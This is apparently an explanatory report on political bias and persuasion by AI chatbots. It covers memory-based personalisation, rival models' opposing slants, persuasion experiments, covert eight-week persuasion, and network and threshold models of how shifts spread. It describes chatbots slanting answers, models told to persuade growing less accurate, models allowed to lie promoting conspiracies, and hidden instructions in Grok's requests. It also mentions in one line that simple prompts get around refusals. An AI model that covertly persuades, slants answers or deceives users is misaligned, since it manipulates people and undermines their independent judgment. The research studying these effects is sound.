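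The direction of chatbots' political bias can also depend on the test. In Denmark, chatbots come out close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). But when the researchers asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, the chatbots disproportionately recommended three other parties, including the Red–Green Alliance on the far left and Liberal Alliance on the right. These recommendations were still biased, but "left-leaning" is a poor description of that bias.

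### Personalisation

These researchers tested models that had no information about a real user. ChatGPT has a memory feature that draws on a user's earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question. A team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy measured the difference in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026 and published preliminary results on CITP Blog. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

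ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, and having two answers under each setting let the team separate this variation from the effect of memory. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations (SD) towards the user's own party. The shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, though the Republican shift on its own could be due to chance. Memory therefore moved the answers for the two parties 0.19 SD further apart, or about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. Turning memory on moved the answer at least one point towards the user's party in 19 percent of cases and at least one point away from it in 14 percent.

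CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the team repeated the experiment with 167 users about a week after the election. The pull towards the user's own party was 0.08 SD. If memory had no such effect, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 7 times in 100. The two rounds together suggest that the effect is real but small.

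Such an effect can polarise opinion instead of moving everyone in the same direction. Suppose that two equal halves of a country give a policy average ratings of 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and that a personalised assistant moves each group half a point further in its own direction. The groups now average 3.5 and 6.5. The national average is still 5, but the gap has grown from 2 points to 3. If one group uses the assistant more than the other, the national average moves too. The Princeton team measured answers rather than opinions, so polarisation remains only a possible consequence.

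Memory also had much less effect than whatever all the users had in common. On news questions that the team asked in both rounds, the average rating was −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it, about ten times the size of the shift towards the user's own party. Some of this may not be bias on ChatGPT's part, since the events themselves may have reflected badly on one side, and the two AI judges may have applied a slanted standard of neutrality.

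The most visible change after the election, an increase in candidate recommendations, also occurred across users. Before the vote, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Afterwards, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616. Half of those 34 answers came with memory on and half with memory off, so personalisation did not explain the increase. The team cannot tell whether it happened because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. ChatGPT also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that had appeared in 78 percent of its voting-advice answers before the election.

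### When companies' models disagree

Companies can also divide the public if their models lean in different directions. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published a comparison of whom two models said to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. Parikh's team told each model to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two picked the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of races.

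The team queried the models through the companies' developer interfaces. When it asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok the same question, both declined to choose. OpenAI objected that the results therefore do not reflect people's experience of ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and produce largely the same recommendations. He also expects such preferences to show up in more general conversations about issues and candidates. The Princeton results support OpenAI on direct recommendations, which real users almost never received before the election.

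In a smaller test, Parikh gave both models the candidates' names in 30 races and switched off their web search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose a Republican in one and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three, so its Republican lean disappeared. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's depends on its searches and sources. With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers. Hidden instructions may also have affected Grok's answers. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens, or short pieces of text, that the researchers couldn't see or remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*.

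This would fit with the Washington Post's test, in which Grok leaned left more often than not. Similar training may give rival models a similar lean, which a company can override through the sources and instructions it chooses. Thirty races with 27 refusals are not enough to establish that, and the two tests asked different questions. But the tests show that a model's lean in one test does not reliably predict how it will behave in another product.

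### Would more providers help?

Ross and colleagues doubt that adding providers would reduce shared errors much. They had seven models choose trades in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's behaviour that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging even an unlimited number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single one, the same as averaging two independent models.

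The 21 pairs provide less independent evidence for this result than their number suggests, because each model appears in six of them. The behaviour that Ross and colleagues compared also included reactions to recent price movements and analysts' views that were the same for every model. Capable models may have behaved alike partly because they all made sensible use of this shared information.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a whole market. When AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in that market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Each simulation used a single family of models, so none tested a mixture. The case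 against relying on diversity is based instead on the comparison of pairs and a mathematical argument. Mixing families reduces errors specific to one family but not errors that come from information they all share.

A rough calculation shows how much difference more providers could make. Suppose that the errors of any two providers' models have a correlation of 0.5, close to the figure for the trading models, that each person adopts the error of the model they use, and that providers have equal shares of the users. The typical error of the public's average view is then 18 percent smaller with three providers than with one, and 26 percent smaller with ten. No number of providers can reduce it by more than 29 percent. If the models' errors were unrelated, three providers would reduce it by 42 percent and ten by 68 percent.

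In practice the shares are far from equal. Aral and colleagues cite an estimate that Google accounted for 92 percent of AI search traffic in August 2025, with seven chatbots splitting the other 8 percent. With those shares and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, the reduction would be only about 4 percent. Making the errors less alike would help only a little more as long as nearly everyone used the same model.

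Variety in sources and instructions may therefore matter as much as the number of companies. The Convovo comparison shows that two assistants can give very different answers when they search for different things. But Rozado warns that if AI systems have different political leanings, people may choose the ones that confirm what they already believe. More providers would help most if people asked several of them the same question, or still discussed the answers with people who use a different provider.

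## How far AI use moves one person's views

To measure how much a chatbot changes people's views, researchers randomly assign some people to talk to it about an issue and others to do something else, then compare the views of the two groups. Most report the difference in points on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Others use standard deviations, or the percentage of people who change sides on a yes-or-no question. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the scale still disagrees, so a ten-point effect does not mean that one person in ten has changed sides.

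The size of the effect depends heavily on how closely an experiment resembles ordinary use, with the largest effects coming from the experiments that resemble it least.

### Models told to persuade

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to argue for particular positions on several hundred political issues. More than 42,000 people in the UK took part. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that a conversation moved their views by about 10 points on average. Depending on the model, that was 41 to 52 percent more than a single written message did. Models persuaded best when they included many facts in their answers, while tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes or background added little. The facts were sometimes wrong, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by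 AI* notes that the chatbots' claims became less accurate the harder they tried to persuade.

Views of well-known candidates moved less, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People likely to vote for Trump moved 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

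The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. About one participant in ten in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior member of the team, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The team chose each chatbot's side at random so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026), a safeguard that an assistant with a built-in slant would lack.

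By 2026, AI systems could out-argue highly skilled persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had UK participants rate a policy, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for another round after practicing for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

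| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. In a separate experiment on behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

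Much of the advantage came from the amount of text. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. This matters for ordinary use because assistants often give long, fact-filled answers even when nobody has asked them to persuade.

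Some models are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The same slant could therefore change people's views more in one product than in another.

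Requiring AI models to be accurate only partly protects people from being misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants rated the models that promoted it as more informative than those that argued against it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened the promotion, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theory. That instruction would not prevent a model from slanting its answers by choosing some true facts and omitting others.

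In all of these experiments, the researchers recruited the participants, chose or approved the issue, and told the model which side to take. The results show how much a model can change people's views once it has their attention.

### Models with no instruction to persuade

An assistant can change a person's beliefs by supplying relevant facts, even when it has not been told to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers removed the instruction to persuade from a chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but still let it provide facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, and the difference from the original version was too small to detect. The effect was much weaker when the chatbot was told to persuade without relying on evidence or reasoned counterargument. Conspiracy theories suit this kind of chatbot unusually well because there is often a lot of evidence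 against them that believers have not seen.

AI summaries can also shift readers' opinions when nobody has asked the model to take a side. Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read accounts of historical events. Those who read a model's default summaries then expressed more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia's accounts. The slant was in how the model told the story, so readers had no argument to notice or resist.

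People may be even less likely to notice a slant when the assistant helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose assistant suggested text favouring one answer were more likely to argue for that answer in the post and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar effects on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) lists opinionated writing assistance among the established ways AI affects what people think. However, the researchers in these experiments made the assistants biased on purpose, and probably more biased than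 most commercial products.

People who don't ask a chatbot will often look elsewhere, so these results should be compared with the effects of other sources. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. But people who learn equally accurate facts can still form different opinions, and accuracy scores would not show that difference.

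*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured opinions directly. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not tell the model to persuade anyone.

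After conversations averaging ten minutes, about 44 percent of those who had discussed policy said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. These figures overstate the conversations' effect on public opinion because they count movement in either direction, and because people rarely give the same rating twice even if nothing has happened in between.

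The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal and found that those that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a model. The people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern.

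Hewitt and colleagues think this suggests that the models' influence was broadly beneficial, though they point out that similar results do not prove that people changed their minds in a similar way. The finding is also evidence of a correlated effect, because ordinary conversations moved average opinion in a consistent pattern across proposals. Many people would welcome that pattern if it resembles what informed citizens would conclude after discussion.

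The conversations did not narrow the range of opinion. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1 points, whereas in the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. Democrats and Republicans also did not move closer together, although they had in the polls. The rise in standard deviation was not clearly larger than in the control group, so it is only weak evidence that the models made people more divided.

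### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Each of those experiments measured the effect of a short encounter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered eight-week field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing this. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

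Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

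The open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the hidden persuasion in standard deviations, but 21 times in percentage points. Rounding explains part of the mismatch, since 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A yes-or-no question also captures only changes large enough to switch someone's answer, so the percentage-point effect depends on how many people were close to switching.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the hidden version had so little effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on policy issues in the UK in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Neither result suggests that hiding the attempt weakens it.

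A more likely reason is that the hidden chatbot had few chances to argue. Someone can use an assistant every day for eight weeks, for recipes, emails and homework, and hardly mention economic policy. If so, the experiment gives a realistic estimate for subjects people seldom raise, but it may underestimate the effect on subjects they ask about often, such as health or an approaching election. If the policy came up often and people ignored the arguments, the result would be reassuring about those subjects too.

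The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 SD between two of them. Adjusting for people's earlier views might bring that closer to 0.025 SD. The true effect of the hidden persuasion could therefore be zero, or two or three times the estimate. Even three times the estimate would be less than a third of the effect of the open conversation, so the main contrast still holds.

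Kalla's comparison also could not detect the influence of any slant that developers had left in the underlying model. The custom chatbot and the unmodified one presumably shared that slant, so its influence would disappear when he subtracted one group's results from the other's. The experiment measured what hidden persuasion added to ordinary chatbot use. Measuring the effect of ordinary use would have required some participants to go without a chatbot or use one with a different slant.

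In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, eight days before Kalla posted his results. He argued that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman tool of persuasion, its effects should be visible, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate campaigns, but it applies much less to an unintended slant in an assistant.

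### From one person to a population

Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects would mostly cancel out across a population. Suppose 60 percent of people support a policy and everyone uses such a chatbot. If 1 percent of each side changes their mind, 0.6 percent of the population stops supporting the policy and 0.4 percent starts, so support falls from 60 to 59.8 percent. If the population is evenly divided to begin with, support does not change, even though many individuals have switched.

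A bias that pushes all users in the same direction does not cancel out. Its direct effect on the population is the share of people who use the assistant multiplied by the average shift among users. If half of all adults use it and support among them rises by 1 percentage point, support among all adults rises by half a point, which is 200,000 people in a country with 40 million adults. This calculation leaves out any influence that users have on non-users.

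However, Kalla's result does not quite justify a 1-point rise among users, because every participant in his experiment heard arguments against their own side and so could switch. When a chatbot argues for the same side with everybody, only people who start out opposed can switch to that side on a yes-or-no question. If half of the users start out opposed and one in 100 of those changes sides, support rises by half a point among users and by only a quarter of a point among all adults. The bias could still add to this effect by keeping some supporters from changing sides.

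Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an AI that agrees with people strengthens their views. In the US voter experiment, talking to a chatbot that favoured the same candidate strengthened people's preferences, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy reduced people's confidence in their views and showed no sign of increasing it, even when the researchers had instructed the AI to strengthen those views. If the second finding is right, a bias shared by AI systems would shift opinion mainly by weakening the views it argues against.

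The slant in a real product may be closer to a common bias than to Kalla's design. According to CITP Blog, ChatGPT rarely told users after the 2026 midterms whom they should have voted for, but when it did, it mostly named Democrats, and personalisation made no substantial difference.

A shift of half a percentage point would not change the outcome for a policy that 70 percent of people support, and it is well within the usual week-to-week movement of polls. In a referendum, it would turn 49.8 percent into a winning 50.3 percent, but a side with 47 percent would still lose. The gap between the two sides would change by a full point, because every vote one side gains is one the other loses. In a parliamentary election, the same shift would occur in every district at once, so all the seats close enough to change hands would go in the same direction.

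Half a percentage point also matters more for rare behaviour. If 2 percent of parents refuse a vaccine, a rise of half a point increases refusals by 25 percent, and the extra refusals may be enough to cause outbreaks where refusal is already common. There is no direct evidence that a 1-point shift in views on an economic policy would carry over to a decision like refusing a vaccine.

By the same arithmetic, hidden persuasion could shift average opinion more than open persuasion, despite its smaller effect per person, if it reaches many more people. An open conversation moved 21 times as many people in Kalla's experiment, but it can only affect people who agree to have it. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million AI-written texts in the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations with voters. That is about 1.2 conversations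 for every 100 texts. Even if each conversation had the 21-point effect, the average would be about a quarter of a point per text sent. Open conversations would need to involve about one person in 21 to match a 1-point shift among everyone.

Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are paying attention. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That would make AI cheaper for campaigns, but not by enough to transform them. Unlike a campaign, the maker of a popular AI assistant already has its users' attention.

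Users also start political conversations themselves. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed people in the UK and found that up to 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. If each of those people moved 4 points in the same direction on the 100-point scale, about as far as Trump supporters did in the US experiment, the average for all voters would move by about half a point. This is a generous estimate, because ordinary answers probably have less effect than a chatbot told to campaign. Kalla's argument is a good response to the fear that chatbots will talk millions of unwilling people out of their politics, but it applies less well to a slant in answers that people have asked for.

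### Whether the effects last or add up

Some of the change from a single conversation lasts for weeks. Rand told AFP, in the report that Vanguard published, that about half of the effect in the political persuasion studies published in late 2025 remained after a month in Britain, and about a third in the United States. He said evidence of effects lasting a month is comparatively rare in social science. The loss of confidence reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* lasted up to 21 days. Other information can also undo a change. When Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims that had raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory, the increase disappeared.

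Fading offers less protection against an assistant that people keep using, since each new answer can renew the effect. Whether small pushes then add up depends on how quickly people lose them. Suppose that a week of use moves a person by an amount a, and that the person keeps a fraction r of all earlier movement from one week to the next. After n weeks, the total is

Total shift = a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

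If r is less than 1, the total levels off at a/(1 − r). If half the effect remains after a month, r is about 0.85 per week. Eight weeks then bring a person 72 percent of the way to that level, so a 1-point shift in Kalla's experiment would eventually level off at about 1.4 points. If only a third remains after a month, r is about 0.78 and the shift levels off at about 1.2 points. If half of all adults used the assistant, the average view among all adults would shift by 0.6 to 0.7 points, assuming that everyone is open to the same push.

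If nothing fades, r is 1 and the shift grows by another point every eight weeks. After a year it would reach 6.5 points among users, or about 3.3 points among all adults. A 1-point shift after eight weeks is consistent with both paths.

The retention figures suggest that the total change in a person's views levels off, but they come from single conversations in which people knew the subject. The effects of small suggestions spread over weeks might fade faster because people hardly notice them, or more slowly because people come to regard the ideas as their own. Repeating an argument that someone has already rejected should add little, and the people who are easiest to persuade will tend to change their minds first. Both would slow the growth even if no one forgot anything. But if even a small part of each week's change is permanent, the total will keep rising slowly after the rest has levelled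 off.

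## How individual shifts spread or fade in a population

A person whose views have shifted slightly still talks, posts and votes, so the shift can reach people who have never used an AI assistant. Whether it grows or fades depends on how people influence each other, which nobody has measured for AI-driven shifts across a whole population. Researchers have instead built mathematical models to work out what would happen under certain assumptions, which may not hold.

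### When AI edits what people post

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who found that AI models slant the posts they edit, also modelled what could happen when people read those posts. They extended a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In their version, each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, people average their initial opinion with the opinions they see from those who influence them. An AI system edits the posts before others read them, so readers react to the edited opinion rather than the writer's own.

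In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν. If m is the share of the writer's opinion x that survives the edit, readers see

Edited opinion = mx + (1 − m)ν

Stubbornness, written λ, is the weight that people give to the opinion they started with. The update rule is then

New opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion the person sees

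Suppose that everyone starts at the same opinion x₀. Without the AI, nobody would move. With it, opinions move until another round would leave them unchanged, which happens when

x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[mx + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for x and subtracting x₀ gives

Final shift = (1 − λ)(1 − m)(ν − x₀)/[1 − m(1 − λ)]

For example, suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI pulls opinions towards 0.7, and each edit keeps 95 percent of the original opinion. One edit moves an opinion by 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. If λ is 0.2, opinions across the population end up 0.033 higher, more than three times the effect of one edit. If λ is 0.5, the final shift is just under 0.01, so the network does not amplify the effect of an edit.

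The shift can exceed a single edit because the AI keeps editing posts by people who have already moved. With λ at 0.2, opinions rise by 0.008 in the first round, and each later round adds 76 percent (0.95 × 0.8) as much as the one before. The total levels off, as the effect of repeated use on one person does if part of it fades every week. About nine-tenths of the shift happens in the first nine rounds, but a round in the model could be a day or a year.

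Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the network amplifies the average effect of one edit whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive. If m is 0.95, the condition holds when λ is below about 0.49.

The rule also implies that people who never use the editing tool move as far as those who do, because people's opinions change only through what they read. If 60 percent of people let the AI edit their posts and everyone mixes evenly, the final shift in the example is 0.021 for users and non-users alike. The effect that users pass on to non-users is called a spillover.

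Whether the AI also narrows the range of opinion depends on who reads whom. In a population that mixes evenly, it moves everyone by the same amount. But suppose two halves of a country start at 0.3 and 0.7 and read only their own side. With λ at 0.2, the first half moves up to 0.367, while the second stays at 0.7 because that is also the AI's fixed point. A third group at 0.9 would move down. One AI system can therefore push different communities in opposite directions while narrowing the range of opinion across the country.

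Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter part had about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They modelled the AI's influence using the pattern of changes that one of Google's Gemma models had made to human-written posts, rather than a fixed pull. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias. The largest shift was 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. Opinion moved furthest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

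A factor of 8.9 is probably too high for a subject like abortion. In the simple version of the model, it would require a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning people would give their own starting opinion at most about a tenth of the weight. Many people hold much firmer views on abortion than that.

Other assumptions could make the simulated shift too large. In the simulation, users of the tool accept every edit, and readers take the edited post as the writer's real opinion. Human readers might notice less of a change in a post than the classifiers did. The model leaves out news events and traditional media. It also assumes that the tool stays in use, but LinkedIn withdrew its own post-improvement feature in 2026, after more than two years.

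The model could also understate the effect of AI edits, because it assumes they affect only readers, while the co-writing experiments found that a slanted assistant can also change the writer's views. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that connecting their model to actual opinion would require a large study of users on a real platform.

### When AI learns from text it has influenced

The AI in that model never changes. Real AI companies keep training new versions, partly on text by people who have themselves used AI. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors that circulate in this way die out and when they grow. They track the average error in people's beliefs and the error in the AI's output, both as distances from the truth. Without any filtering of the AI's output, their two equations are

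People's next error = (1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) × people's error + μ × AI's error]

AI's next error = γ × AI's error + (1 − γ) × people's error

In the first equation, people get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Errors that people pass to each other grow or shrink by a factor α, which is above 1 if, for example, a platform promotes false but exciting posts. People then drop a share δ of the error by checking or forgetting. In the second equation, γ is the weight given to older data in retraining, and the remaining weight goes to new text from the public.

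The second equation always moves the AI's error towards people's error. Once the two are equal, the first equation multiplies people's error by (1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ] in each period. Both errors shrink if this number is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Bos and Bosi's theorem, which also covers filtering, gives the same condition for the case without filtering.

| Quantity | Errors die out | Errors grow |
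|---|---|---|
| α, growth of errors between people | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| μ, share of information from AI | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| δ, share of error that people drop | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ] | 0.85 | 1.09 |

As long as some new text enters the training data, the weight of older data, γ, affects only how fast errors shrink or grow, not which of the two happens. With γ at 0.9, errors eventually shrink by about 4 percent per period in the first case and grow by about 3 percent in the second. With γ at 0.5, the rates are about 10 and 6 percent.

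In this model, AI that retrains on public text cannot make errors grow in a society where they would otherwise die out, a more reassuring result than the paper's title suggests. The expression in the condition is a weighted average of α(1 − δ), the growth of errors in a society without AI, and 1 − δ, which is always below 1. The average can therefore exceed 1 only if α(1 − δ) already does.

Retraining can still do harm in a society where people already spread errors faster than they correct them. In the unstable case, people's error would level off at about 1.5 times the AI system's if the AI's error stayed constant. Retraining removes this limit because the AI's error rises along with people's.

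Bos and Bosi argue that regulators would need to filter more of the AI's error as a society came to depend more on AI. They derive this for societies where errors would die out without AI, but under their formula the required filtering in those societies is negative at every level of AI use, so no filtering is necessary. Where errors would grow without AI, the required filtering falls as AI use rises. With α at 1.3 and δ at 0.1, a filter has to remove 64 percent of the AI's error if people get 20 percent of their information from AI, but only 8 percent if they get 50 percent from it.

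In the model, only communication between people multiplies errors by α, so more AI helps because information from AI replaces some of that communication. This assumption would fail if AI made errors more convincing or easier to share. The model also holds δ constant, although people may check less when they rely on an assistant.

Errors can grow in this model without public opinion shifting in any one direction, because the model measures only how far people are from the truth. Two people who are wrong in opposite ways count the same as two who share a mistake. The measure also doesn't suit questions of value, which have no agreed truth. Bos and Bosi's equations are an approximation for small errors, so they cannot show how large a growing error would become. The equations also leave out how companies select public text before training on it.

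Retraining an AI on its users' writing can remove its slant. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who compromise between the style they prefer and the style of a shared AI system. If the AI never changes, it pulls everyone towards its own style. If it retrains on what they write, and all of them conform to the same degree, it ends up at the average of their preferred styles, whatever style it started with. The writers still differ from each other as much as they did with the unchanging AI. If some conform less than others, their preferences have more influence on the AI's final style.

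The shift also disappears in the editing model if the AI's fixed point ν gradually follows the average opinion and people are at least slightly stubborn. In both cases people keep returning to their own preferences, whereas in Bos and Bosi's model only checking and forgetting reduce the error.

Thejaswi and colleagues' theory is about style, not opinion, and they tested it only on artificial data. It also covers only the slant that comes from users' text, but the preferences of the people who rate answers, or a line in the system prompt, can put the same slant back into every new version of a model.

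### Sudden changes in behaviour

Opinions in these models change gradually, but behaviour can change abruptly because people often wait to see what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the share of a group that must act before that person will. Workers considering a strike have such thresholds, as do people who want to leave a boring lecture.

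His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join in and the riot would end there, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

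The rule behind the example is short. If a share r of the group is acting now, the share acting in the next round is

F(r) = share of people whose threshold is r or lower

In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and that number is the person's threshold. If r is the share of the crowd that has joined and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are met at that point, the riot stops growing when F(r) equals r. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, in which everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only one person riots. Newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens with a single troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. Granovetter therefore warned that a group's behaviour is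 a poor guide to what its members want.

An assistant could cause a sudden change by slightly lowering many people's thresholds, for instance by making a step sound more reasonable to everyone who asks about it. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve, a case Granovetter also studied, with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 12 points. Under his rule, participation then stops at 4 percent. If the assistant lowers every threshold by one point, almost everyone ends up taking part.

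| Round | Participation if the average threshold is 25 | Participation if it is 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 4% | 11% |
| 12 | 4% | 19% |
| 13 | 4% | 35% |
| 14 | 4% | 82% |

Most of the change happens in the last two rounds, but its cause was there from the beginning, so someone who looked for it in round 13 would miss it. The result also depends on where the population starts. If the average threshold fell from 35 to 34 instead, participation would stay below 1 percent, and the same influence would have almost no visible effect.

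The friends in the story of the Indulging Advice Bot could have gone through a small version of this process, with the bot lowering each friend's threshold for quitting.

Granovetter's paper did not test the model on real groups, and the example of the crowd assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make mistakes at an average rate of about 3 percent. They used an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, which Granovetter had identified as a tipping point. Without mistakes, a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the others failed. With mistakes, nearly all succeeded within 25 rounds, because occasionally someone joined early and brought the number of participants up to the next person's threshold.

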